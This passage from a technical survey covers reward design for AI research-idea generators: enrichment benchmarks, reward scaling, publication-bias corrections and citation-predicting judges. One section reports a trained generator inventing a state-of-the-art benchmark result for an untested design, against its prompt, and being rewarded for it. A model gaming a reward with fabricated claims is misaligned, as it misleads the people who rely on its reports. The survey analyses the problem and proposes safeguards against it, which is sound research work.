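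Bias remains even with a fixed executor, because the generator can learn which ideas that executor handles well, and a strong executor may fill gaps in a vague idea. A developer can check for both problems by running a sample of ideas through a second executor and comparing the rankings.

### Learning from completed biology experiments

Some laboratory experiments leave records so complete that a developer can look up results instead of running a new experiment. A CRISPR screen switches many genes off (or, in some versions, on) and records which changes affect a trait, such as whether cells resist a drug. Genes with an effect are called hits. A genome-wide screen covers around 20,000 genes, so it already includes the result for almost any proposal to test a particular gene.

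*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model called AssayFormer on 1,349 screens from before 2021 and tested it on 20 from after 2021. AssayFormer takes a description of the screen and picks 100 genes to test. It then receives data on which were hits and picks another 100, for ten rounds. It chooses from a fixed list, so it is a much narrower idea generator than one that writes proposals.

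Training has three stages. Edwards and colleagues first compute a profile for each gene from its record across the training screens. They then reveal part of a screen's results and train the model to predict the remaining hits. Finally, they apply GRPO to full ten-round campaigns, running eight per screen with random variation in the choices. The reward in each round is

$$r_t = \text{hits in AssayFormer's batch} - \text{hits in a frozen model's batch}$$

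The frozen model chooses its batch without the results of earlier rounds. Subtracting its hits removes the credit for genes that are easy to guess, such as those that are hits in many screens. In one example from the paper, a batch chosen with the earlier results contained 11 hits and a batch chosen without them contained 7. That difference would give a reward of 4.

Edwards and colleagues compared AssayFormer with methods that learn only from the current screen, methods that use past screens, and general language models. They also tried a combination in which a language model picks the genes for the first three rounds and AssayFormer picks them for the other seven. Enrichment is the number of hits relative to random choice.

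| Method | Enrichment | Share of all hits found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.04 | 4.9% |
| BioBO, which learns only from the current screen | 2.59 | 12.2% |
| Genes ranked by how often they were hits before | 2.87 | 14.9% |
| AssayFormer before GRPO | 3.83 | 18.3% |
| BPMF, a statistical model of past screens | 4.49 | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.81 | 25.2% |
| AssayFormer after GRPO | 4.83 | 23.2% |
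| Gemini 3.1 Pro, then AssayFormer | 5.67 | 27.7% |

GRPO raised AssayFormer's enrichment by about a quarter. The combination beat every other method after testing about 5% of the genes, with 18% more enrichment than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its lead in the share of hits found was smaller, at 27.7% against 25.2%, and AssayFormer alone found fewer hits than GPT-5.6 Sol. One reason the two measures differ is that the enrichment score does not penalize a method for picking a real gene that the original screen never tested.

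GRPO helped much less when Edwards and colleagues trained a language model for the same job. Imitating a stronger model raised Qwen3.6-27B's enrichment from 2.65 to 3.56, and GRPO added only another 0.13.

AssayFormer's choices became more varied after GRPO rather than collapsing. A measure of how many biological pathways its genes covered within a screen rose from 42.7 to 46.7. The set-up probably helped, because the model cannot pick the same gene twice, no pick can crash, and the reward gives no extra credit for finding the obvious hits.

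Nobody has tested AssayFormer in a live laboratory. The benchmark treats each recorded result as certain, although repeating a screen might give a different list of hits. Edwards and colleagues also chose test screens on which a language model already showed some ability to predict hits, so the results may not hold for harder cases. The language models may also have been trained on papers about the test screens, which would inflate both their scores and the combination's.

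### Scaling the reward

GRPO's advantages depend on how the reward gap between a failure and an ordinary result compares with the gap between an ordinary result and an excellent one. Multiplying every reward by ten, or adding five to each, leaves the advantages unchanged.

For the pre-training task, a developer could measure improvement over the starting code and set a floor:

$$r = \max\left(\frac{3.255 - \text{loss}}{0.114},\ -0.1\right)$$

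A failed run would also get −0.1, so crashing would never pay better than an honest run that made the loss worse.

| | Reward of 1/loss | Rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best idea from the search (loss 3.141) | 0.318 | 1 |
| No improvement (loss 3.255) | 0.307 | 0 |
| Failed run | 0 | −0.1 |
| How often the best idea must run to beat a safe one that runs 95% of the time | 92% | 9% |

This calculation has not been tested, and the post-training results suggest that rescaling alone may not prevent a collapse. Rescaling could also produce a generator whose ideas rarely run, which wastes computing time. The developer should log the execution rate separately from the reward and increase the penalty if the rate falls too far.

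### Scoring failed runs

A score of zero can mean that the idea was bad, that the executor wrote faulty code or that a machine broke down. If a machine broke down, the experiment should be rerun without being scored. If the code crashes, a second executor can try the idea before it counts as a failure. A run that finishes with a very high loss is a valid result and should be scored as usual.

Some failures also provide useful information. In one task in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), a program must be fast and reach a required accuracy. When a fast program narrowly misses the accuracy target, the agent gets the program's time and accuracy instead of a generic crash message, and can use them in its next proposal. A training reward could also give partial credit for near misses, as long as a near miss never earns more than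 a success.

Penalizing computing time can also give a script that crashes a higher reward than one that works. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) subtracts a penalty for every second that a script runs. For example, with a penalty of 0.01 per second, a working script that scores 0.8 after 100 seconds would get a reward of −0.2, while one that crashes on its first line would get about 0. To prevent this, Tian and Yang penalize every failure as if it had run for the full time limit and subtract another 10 points.

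That penalty suits an agent that writes its own code and can learn to avoid bugs, but it would be a poor choice for a generator that depends on a separate executor. Adding a 10-point penalty to the 1/loss reward would make avoiding a failure worth over 900 times as much as the best improvement, instead of 27 times.

### Repeating the measurements

Rescaling the reward amplifies random differences between runs as well as small improvements. If two runs of the same code differ by 0.01 in loss, the 1/loss reward changes by about 0.001, but the rescaled reward changes by 0.09, which is almost as large as the penalty for a failure.

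Large groups make this worse. Among 128 ideas that have no effect on performance, the luckiest will on average appear about 2.6 standard deviations better than the starting code. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, that is a false improvement of 0.026, or nearly a quarter of the best real improvement.

As with replication, only the most promising ideas need retesting. Running the top 13 of 128 ideas three more times takes 39 extra runs, about 30% more computing. The reward for those ideas should come from the new runs alone, because the first result was used in selecting them and is probably too high.

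Repeating an experiment on the same data does not show whether the idea works elsewhere. Lu and colleagues keep half of each task's evaluation hidden from the AI doing the research, which helps detect methods that fit only the visible half. Si and colleagues warn that their best ideas may not transfer to larger models or other datasets. A developer who plans to use the ideas at a larger scale should also test the shortlisted ideas at that scale.

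## Correcting for failures that were never published

A developer who cannot afford new experiments can train a reward model on published results. But researchers publish most of their successes and few of their failures. This publication bias, also called the file-drawer problem, makes ideas look far more likely to work than they are.

The 1,000 ideas from the replication example show how large the distortion can be. One test of each idea gave 125 positive results and 875 negative ones. If researchers publish every positive result but only a tenth of the negatives, the success rate in print is

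$$\frac{125}{125 + 87.5} \approx 59\%$$

The true rate is 12.5%.

### What a reward model learns from the published record

If the chance of publication depends only on the result, the odds of success in print equal the true odds multiplied by a constant:

$$\text{odds in print} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{\text{share of positives published}}{\text{share of negatives published}}$$

In the example the constant is 10. A reward model that fits the published record perfectly would make these predictions:

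| True chance of a positive result | Predicted chance |
|---|---|
| 2% | 17% |
| 12.5% | 59% |
| 50% | 91% |

The predictions are far too high, but they rank the ideas correctly, and GRPO only compares ideas within a group. However, they distort the gaps between ideas. The true gap between the best idea and the middle one is 37.5 points, but the predicted gap is 32, while the gap between the middle idea and the worst grows from 10.5 points to 42. Training on these predictions therefore pushes the generator strongly away from hopeless ideas and less strongly towards excellent ones.

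One fix is to reward the logarithm of the predicted odds. The bias then adds the same amount, $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, to every idea's reward, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so the developer doesn't need to know the constant. But log odds exaggerate differences between very unlikely ideas, such as one with a 0.1% chance and one with a 1% chance.

Neither the ranking nor this fix works if researchers in some fields publish a smaller share of their failures than those in others. Suppose 20% of ideas work in one field, where researchers publish half their failures, and 10% work in another, where they publish one failure in fifty. If every success is published, the success rates in print are 33% and 85%. A generator trained on those figures would favour the second field, even though its ideas work half as often.

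When failures go unpublished, the reward model also can't learn which ideas failed. In the example, about 788 of the 1,000 ideas leave no published record, although each seemed plausible enough for someone to test. If the generator proposes one of them again, the reward model can only compare it with published ideas, many of which worked. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solid-state battery materials, where several groups have tried and dropped the same families of compounds without publishing a negative result. Training on more papers would not help, because those papers leave out the same failures.

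### How many failures go missing

The clearest measurements of unpublished failures come from medicine. Drug companies that want to use a trial to get a drug approved must register it with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before running it, and then report the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what appeared in journals.

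| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of trials looked positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's files. The drugs' average advantage over placebo also looked about a third larger, at 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31.

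Unlike the 22 missing trials, the 11 in the middle of the table were published, but as successes. Each had failed on the main measure chosen in advance, and its paper highlighted some other, positive result. Nine of the papers left out the failed measure altogether. A reward model trained on these journals would receive 48 success labels, and 11 of them (23%) would be wrong.

Reporting has improved since then. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported all 15 positive trials accurately, along with 7 of the 15 others. Of the remaining eight, six went unpublished and two appeared only in a joint paper that presented a positive result. The journals exaggerated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as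 before. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration disappeared.

Psychology has no regulator's files, but it has registered reports, where a journal reviews the question and methods and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies, which might make them more likely to fail, but leaving out direct replications raised the 44% only to 50%.

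These figures give a rough estimate of the constant in the formula above:

| Literature | Positive in the fuller record | Positive in ordinary publications | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older antidepressants | 51% | 94% | 15 |
| Newer antidepressants | 50% | 71% | 2.4 |
| Psychology | 44% | 96% | 31 |

The tenfold distortion in the 1,000-idea example is therefore within the range researchers have found. The psychology estimate is the least certain, because the two kinds of paper tested different hypotheses, and researchers may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas. That estimate also includes the effect of researchers analyzing their data in several ways until a result looks positive.

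Researchers, as well as journals, keep failures out of print. *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) cites a study of completed social science experiments which found that researchers never submitted many of their null results. Some published failures may still be missing from a training set, since AI summaries of the literature can omit negative findings, according to *Dead Science Walking* (2026). A developer who uses a language model to extract results from papers should check a sample of the negative results by hand.

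### Does adding failed experiments help?

Chemistry provides the best evidence, because a failed reaction is easy to record in the same form as a successful one. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues at Haverford College trained a model on nearly 4,000 attempts to make crystalline materials. They had to copy the failed attempts out of unpublished notes, according to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016). ChemistryViews reports that the model's recommended reactions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those of experienced chemists. Because this result compares a model with people, it does not show how well the same model would have done without the failures, although it is often cited as proof that failures are valuable.

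*Machine Learning for Chemical Reactivity* (Strieth-Kalthoff, Sandfort and colleagues, 2022) tested that more directly by damaging data on four common types of reaction in three ways: adding measurement error, narrowing the range of reactions, and removing failures. Removing failures harmed predictions most, and adding measurement error harmed them least. Bisht and colleagues, describing this study, report that the correlation between predicted and actual yields fell from 0.78 to 0.49 when the training data had the same mix of successes and failures as the published literature. The damage was worse with smaller training sets. Adding a few thousand varied examples, including failures, improved predictions substantially.

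In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to separate successful chemical reactions from failed ones. They then used it as the reward model for a language model that predicts what a reaction will produce. The alternative, fine-tuning, trained the language model only on the successful reactions.

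| Training data | Fine-tuning on successes | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 22 successes, 748 failures | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 successes, 748 failures | 68.5% | 63.2% |

The percentages are accuracy on successful reactions that the model had not seen. Training on failures helped when successes were scarce, as they usually are for research ideas, but imitation worked better once there were ten times as many successes. The failures in this test were artificial, and the gain was smaller with real laboratory data and few successes, from 42.7% to 44.1% on the test set.

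### Recording failures before they disappear

Registered reports and trial registries record a study before its result can affect whether it is published. They are the most trustworthy sources of failures, but there aren't many of them. Psychology had only 71 published registered reports by November 2018. More than 300 journals offered the format by late 2021, though Turner and colleagues note that major medical journals have been slow to adopt it.

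Registries cover far more studies, but compliance is patchy. US law requires researchers to register many clinical trials and post the results, yet the government had left more than $5 billion in fines for violations uncollected by the time of the 2022 study. A registered trial with no posted result may still be running or may have stopped for lack of money, so it is not necessarily a failure.

Developers can also use a registry to measure how optimistic a reward model is. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes giving language models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and comparing the models' predicted chances of success with the results. The paper reports no results from this test, but a developer could run it on a reward model. The trials should have finished after the model's training data ends, since otherwise the model may recall the results.

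Bisht and colleagues propose a public registry for experiments that AI systems run themselves, which would automatically receive each hypothesis before testing begins. A developer can keep a private registry without waiting for anyone else. The system should save each idea and its success criterion before the executor starts work, so that disappointing runs stay in the data.

Some systems already keep complete logs. *Scientist World*, the source of the small generator tested in the previous section, includes records of about 6,400 hours of AI research. Lu and colleagues stored an average of 25 experiments per attempt, each with its log and score. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, converted failed attempts into short structured records that research agents consulted before choosing their next experiment. On problems involving nonlinear equations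 from physics, these agents solved tasks that agents without the records could not. Wang used the failures as memory, not as a training reward, but the result suggests they contain information worth keeping.

Complete logs have their own bias, because they cover only what one laboratory or system tried. Bustillo and Rodrigues (2023), in *A focus on the use of real-world datasets for yield prediction*, discuss a model that predicted yields well on data from high-throughput experiments, in which equipment runs many small reactions under standard conditions. The same model did poorly on a drug company's historical records. Equipment errors also cause some logged failures. *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* points out that tiny errors in dispensing liquids can noticeably change the results of small-scale reactions. Logs should therefore include the raw measurements and conditions as well as a pass or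 fail label.

### Weighting the failures that did get published

If a tenth of failures are published, each published failure can count ten times in training. The 87.5 published failures in the example then count as 875, and the success rate returns to 12.5%. This method, called inverse probability weighting, can use a different weight for each field, unlike the log-odds reward.

The probability of publication is hard to estimate. The corrected success rate is 22% if the developer assumes that a fifth of failures get published, but 6.7% if the developer assumes a twentieth. The published papers alone may not help narrow this down. A common check plots each study's effect against its size, because missing small failures should leave a gap on one side of the plot. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* applied this check to the published trials in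 Turner and colleagues' older data and found no visible gap for any of the 12 drugs, although 23 of the 74 trials were missing. Developers can get a better estimate by following a registered set of studies and counting how many get published.

Even accurate weights can't make up for kinds of failure that nobody publishes, because there are no examples to weight. Published failures may also be unusual, such as large trials or refutations of famous claims, and weighting them tenfold trains the model as if they were typical. Weighting also doesn't correct a failure that a journal reported as a success.

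### Treating untested ideas as unlabelled

An idea with no published result may have failed, or nobody may have tried it. Scoring all such ideas as failures penalizes good ones for being new. Positive-unlabelled learning avoids this by training on known successes and a pool of unlabelled ideas that contains both successes and failures.

Boser, Spies and Glorius (2026), in *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, used this method to recover missing failures in chemistry:

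1. They moved some known successes, called spies, into the unlabelled pool.
2. They trained a classifier to tell the remaining known successes from everything in the pool.
3. They used the spies' scores to set a threshold that most spies exceeded.
4. They labelled the cases below the threshold as failures and discarded the other unlabelled cases.
5. They trained a model to predict yields from the known successes and the inferred failures.

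Tests of the method used complete datasets with the failures hidden. In the first dataset, 91% of the inferred failures were real, and the method found 66% of the failures in the pool. The average error in predicted yield was 11.1 percentage points with successes alone, 6.8 with the inferred failures added and 4.0 with all the true results. On a much more varied dataset, adding the inferred failures reduced the error from 27.9 to 12.3 points, compared with 7.1 with all the true results. The smallest improvement was 1.6 points.

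The method assumes that every success has the same chance, $c$, of being reported. The classifier's score is then $c$ times the true chance of success. If $c$ is 0.6, a score of 0.3 means a 50% chance. A constant multiplier doesn't affect GRPO, so under this assumption a developer could use the scores as rewards without knowing $c$.

The assumption fails in real research, because a surprising success is more likely to be published than a dull one. A classifier trained on published successes would therefore partly learn what editors like, which is another form of judged promise. Boser and colleagues' test could not reveal this problem, because they chose which successes to hide without regard to how interesting they were. Their unlabelled pool also consisted of reactions that chemists had thought worth running, while a generator can propose ideas unlike anything researchers have tried.

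Whichever correction a developer uses, a small set of new experiments can test it. The developer would pick 40 of the generator's ideas at random, run them all and keep every result. If the reward model has learned the 59% success rate from the example, it will predict about 24 successes, but only about 5 will occur. Forty experiments are enough to reveal a large bias but not to correct it precisely, because 5 successes in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 26%. Estimating a separate correction for each field would take many more experiments.

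## Building a reward from citation counts

Citation records cover both popular and unpopular papers. But a newly generated idea has no citations, so a developer cannot use a citation count directly as its reward. Two systems from 2026 instead train a reward model to predict citations from the text of published papers, then reward the generator for ideas that the model predicts will be cited.

### Predicting which paper gets more citations

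Raw counts favour older papers and busier fields. To reduce this problem, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, only compared papers from the same subcategory and a similar publication date. They started with 2.1 million papers published through 2024 and kept a pair if the higher count, $c_{hi}$, and the lower count, $c_{lo}$, were far enough apart:

$$c_{hi} - c_{lo} \ge 8 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c_{hi} - c_{lo}}{c_{hi}} \ge 0.3$$

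A pair of papers with 12 and 4 citations qualifies, but a pair with 100 and 80 does not, because the gap is only 20%. This rule produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

They then trained a judge model to pick the more cited paper in each pair. The judge reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning and chooses one. They trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

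| Judge | Accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs | Accuracy on 904 pairs from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 58.1% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 69.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 82.7% | 83.1% |

An answer counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper whichever one is shown first, so random guessing would score 25%. The larger trained judge slightly beat GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 81.6% on the first test. Both tests are easier than many of the training pairs because they require larger citation gaps between the paired papers. The 2025 test also measures only early citations, since Tong and colleagues collected the counts in July 2026.

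The judge could have memorized which papers became famous. To check, Tong and colleagues tested it on 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after the release of both Qwen models. The larger judge still scored 81.4%, up from 69.6% before training.

They also tested whether the judge was only recognizing prominent researchers or popular topics:

- **Author and institution.** Each of 541 pairs involved the same computer science faculty member, the same quarter of the year and the same subcategories.
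- **Topic.** Each of 245 pairs had titles and abstracts with similar meanings, as measured by a separate model, as well as the same subcategories and year.

Training raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these pairs, so prominence and broad topic can't explain the whole improvement, though they may explain some of it on other pairs. In one published example, the judge correctly chose Google's report on Gemini 2.5 over a paper on extracting data from text, citing the report's "brand power". Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot remove every bias from citation data.

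The judge's skill carried over to some other measures and fields. It picked the paper with better peer-review scores 88.5% of the time and the one with more online attention 86.3% of the time. Biology was harder, with accuracy on 160 pairs of preprints rising only from 65.0% to 70.6%.

### Rewarding the idea that wins most comparisons

The generator in this system reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and proposes a follow-up, also as a title and abstract. For each paper it writes a group of $G$ ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

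$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} s(o_i, o_j)$$

Here $s(o_i, o_j)$ is 1 if the judge expects idea $i$ to get more citations than idea $j$, and 0 otherwise. Four ideas need six comparisons, which might turn out like this:

| Idea | Beats | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and D | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | C and D | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | D | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | None | 0.00 | −1.34 |

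This works even if the judge is inconsistent. If C beat A instead, A, B and C would each have two wins and an advantage of +0.58, while D would get −1.73.

Win rates also prevent the identical scores within a group that waste so many experiments under a yes-or-no reward. Four ideas cannot all tie, because each would need one and a half wins, and a tie in any even-sized group would likewise require a fractional number of wins. The drawback is that the generator gets an update even when the ideas are equally good and the judge's choices are arbitrary.

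The average reward in a group is always 0.5, whether the ideas are all excellent or all terrible, so developers can't use it to see whether training is working. They should instead regularly compare new ideas with a fixed set from the original model.

Tong and colleagues used groups of eight, which need 28 comparisons each, or 112,000 for one pass through their 4,000 training papers. They used the smaller judge for this, which is 77.3% accurate, compared with 82.7% for the larger one. That accuracy was measured on pairs of separate papers with large citation gaps. Eight follow-ups to one paper are likely to be much more alike, and nobody knows how accurately the judge can rank them.

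### Sorting ideas into citation bins

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan object in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) that Tong and colleagues' judge compares papers with different aims, so its comparisons may reflect how popular a topic is or how the results are worded in the abstract. Their own reward model scores how well an idea addresses a particular research goal.

They took 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024. A language model turned each into a research goal of four to six sentences and an idea description of eight to twelve, with instructions to leave out all results. They estimate that this step cost about $75. They then divided each paper's citations by its age in years and sorted the papers into five bins:

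| Bin | Citations per year | Reward for an idea predicted to land there |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Up to 0.32 | 0 |
| Low | 0.32 to 5 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 5 to 15 | 2.5 |
| High | 15 to 40 | 3.75 |
| Very high | 40 or more | 5 |

A five-year-old paper with 60 citations averages 12 a year, which puts it in the medium bin. The rewards rise in equal steps, so moving from very low to low adds as much reward as moving from high to very high. A developer who cares mainly about rare successes could make the top steps larger.

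The reward model and the generator were trained on separate halves of the papers, which makes it harder for the generator to score well by reproducing papers that the reward model has memorized. The generator, Qwen3-8B, first learned to imitate the idea descriptions and was then trained with a variant of GRPO on groups of four.

The reward model put 48.0% of test papers in the correct bin and 90.6% within one bin of it. GPT-5, without special training, put 27.7% in the correct bin, and guessing would get about 20% because the bins are nearly equal in size.

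Part of that accuracy is useless for training the generator, because knowing which goals attract citations does not help GRPO choose between ideas for the same goal. The best of the simple word-frequency models that Kale and colleagues also tried scored 34.5% from the goal alone and 36.2% from the goal and idea together, so the idea added less than two percentage points. The full reward model may learn much more from the idea, but Kale and colleagues did not test it on goals alone.

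Their dataset also has the weakness they criticize. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the reward model does not learn from competing ideas for the same goal. A developer could hold out groups of papers that address the same problem and measure how accurately the reward model ranks the papers in each group, which matters more than the 48.0%.

Using only the predicted bin also throws away information. Suppose the reward model gives one idea a 60% chance of medium and a 40% chance of high, and another idea a 60% chance of medium and a 40% chance of low. Both are most likely to be medium, so both earn 2.5. Averaging the bin scores, weighted by their probabilities, would give them 3.0 and 2.0 and leave fewer groups with identical scores.

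### What the AI evaluators found

Both systems learned from real citations, but neither paper measured outcomes for the generated ideas. Nobody carried out the ideas, and AI models judged whether they had improved.

Tong and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro which of two ideas would be cited more, and took the majority vote. They also ran a valuable control, training a second generator with the same judge model *before* it had learned from citations. These are the 30-billion-parameter generators' win rates against their original model:

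| Judge used for the reward | Follow-ups to papers from January to July 2025 | Follow-ups to papers from August to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |

On the first set, the citation data added 8.5 points to the win rate. Two equally good generators would each win 50% of the time, and optimizing against the untrained judge had already produced 23 of the 31.5 points above that level. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on promise as judged by an ordinary AI model.

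The size of the citation effect is also uncertain because each set contains only 200 papers. Treating the two win rates as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 17 points for the 8.5-point difference. Combining both sets gives a difference of 10.5 points, with an interval of about 5 to 16, so the effect is probably real by this measure. But citation training may have made the judge more consistent between the two orders of presentation, which would help the generator even if the judge had learned nothing about impact.

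The evaluation can't settle whether the ideas are better, because the evaluators answered the same question as the reward model, with the same prompt. Any feature that misleads both will raise both the reward and the final score. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro preferred the trained generator's idea partly because it was "better-branded". Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that its majority vote picks the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time. That shows the panel can recognize successful papers, which is easier than predicting the success of an idea nobody has tried.

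Kale and colleagues tried to reduce this circularity. Their evaluators saw the goal, the original paper's idea and the generated idea, and decided whether the generated one was at least comparable in expected scientific contribution. By majority vote, the share judged impactful rose from 30.66% for the original model to 51.66% after reinforcement learning. The individual evaluators disagreed widely:

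| Evaluator | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |

All three evaluators rated the final generator highest, and with 7,472 test goals this is not due to chance. But the same ideas were rated impactful 20%, 51% or 82% of the time, depending on which model evaluated them. The majority vote does not resolve this, because one evaluator is strict and another lenient, so the vote mostly matches the rating from GPT-4o, which falls between them. The evaluators also disagreed about whether imitation had helped at all.

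The design of the test may favour the trained generator. The evaluators had instructions to reject vague or generic ideas, and Kale and colleagues describe the trained generator's ideas as more detailed, with clearer components and procedures. Detail is useful in a proposal, but a generator can add it without making the idea more likely to work. The evaluators also knew which idea came from the published paper and how well cited that paper was.

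Kale and colleagues also report a score that gives extra weight to matching a highly cited paper. By their description, each success earns 1 to 5 points, depending on the matched paper's citation bin. The published figures can't have come from that formula, because the final generator's 3,860 successes would average at least 0.93 points per test goal even if they matched the least-cited papers possible, and the reported average is 0.763. A range of 0 to 4 points would fit the reported figures. The percentages above do not depend on this formula.

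Other evidence suggests caution about AI evaluators in general. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 researchers on AI-written research proposals. Fourteen AI judges agreed with the researchers on overall quality between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time, and only three exceeded 60% agreement on feasibility. The researchers' votes were also judgments of the proposals' promise rather than measures of downstream outcomes.

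Other work already uses citation predictors as evaluators. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* uses Tong and colleagues' larger judge to compare its own generator's proposals with reconstructed grant proposals. A high win rate means that the judge *predicts* more citations for the generator's proposals. If someone trained a generator against that judge, its win rate under the same judge would provide almost no evidence of impact.

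Tong and colleagues say their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real impact because nobody tested them, and they suggest carrying out some of the ideas. Kale and colleagues call their own evaluation "only an approximation of real scientific usefulness".

### How invented results can earn a reward

One of Kale and colleagues' examples concerns face anti-spoofing, which means detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition system. The trained generator proposed a design called MAViT and wrote that it achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets with far fewer labelled examples than usual. Nobody had built or tested MAViT, and the prompt had explicitly banned performance claims, including the phrase "state-of-the-art". The evaluation still counted the idea as impactful. The original model's idea for the same goal contained no benchmark claim.

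Training on finished papers could teach this in two ways, the first of which is imitation. Researchers write up a method after testing it, so they often mix what it does with how well it works. Kale and colleagues told the extraction model to remove results, but they list extraction errors among their limitations. With some 35,000 training examples, a few claims about results probably slipped through, and the generator would have learned to write them too.

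The reward model can then reinforce the habit. A strong result in a published abstract usually reflects a real experiment and is a reasonable sign that the paper will be cited. Tong and colleagues' judge used this sign in one correct prediction, where it gave a paper's "stronger empirical claims" as a reason to expect more citations. A generator can write the same claim without doing the experiment. In the four-idea example, if adding an invented result made D beat the other three, its advantage would go from −1.34 to +1.34.

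Neither paper counts claims about imaginary experiments, so we don't know how common they are. In Tong and colleagues' examples, the original model's abstracts also report such experiments, so training is not the only cause. The prompt is probably another, because it asks for an abstract like one in a typical academic paper.

AI evaluators are unlikely to catch the problem. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a small blind study in which a judge that saw only the text often could not distinguish ideas that someone had carried out from untested ones. Letting the judge search the literature did not fix this.

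Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, warn about the same loophole in a system that trains generators on individual researchers' preferences. To guard against it, one model rewrites each idea in neutral language before the reward model scores it, removing promotional language and unsupported certainty. Another model subtracts up to 1 point for unfaithfulness, which includes presenting expected results as established ones.

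Their tests support the quality penalties more clearly than the rewriting. An AI evaluator preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons with a version that had no quality penalties, and in 45 of 76 with a version that had no rewriting. The second result could easily be due to chance. The version without quality penalties dropped five at once, including those for novelty and feasibility, so the first result does not show how much the faithfulness penalty contributed.

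A developer using citations can also address the problem earlier by removing results from the published abstracts before training the reward model, so that the model has less opportunity to learn that claiming success leads to citations. The generator should write proposals in the future tense instead of abstracts of finished papers. To check whether these measures are working, the developer can count how many of the generator's ideas claim completed experiments, both before training and at regular intervals during it.

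## Biases that a citation reward passes on

Even a proposal with no invented results can earn a high citation reward for reasons unrelated to its merit. Papers attract citations through luck, famous authors and crowded topics as well as through good ideas. A reward model receives only the text, so the causes that distort its scores are mainly those detectable in it. The other causes add noise to the labels, but this largely averages out over hundreds of thousands of papers.

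### Cumulative advantage

Researchers often find papers through other papers' references, so a paper with many citations tends to gain more. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the gospel verse in which those who have much receive more.

Nobody can rerun history to check whether a famous paper would become famous again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts avoided this problem by using songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers. Some participants chose songs without seeing what others had downloaded. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight separate "worlds" and saw the download counts from their own world.

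Downloads were concentrated on fewer songs in all eight worlds than among the independent listeners, and a song's share of downloads varied more from world to world. Both effects grew when the site ranked the songs by popularity. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The experiment studied songs rather than papers, but Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets.

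A large citation gap is weak evidence that one paper is better than another. Suppose two equally good papers start with one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with probability proportional to its current count. Once they have 100 citations between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. In this model, 83% of pairs meet Tong and colleagues' minimum gap of 8 citations and 30%, compared with about 9% if a coin flip decided each citation.

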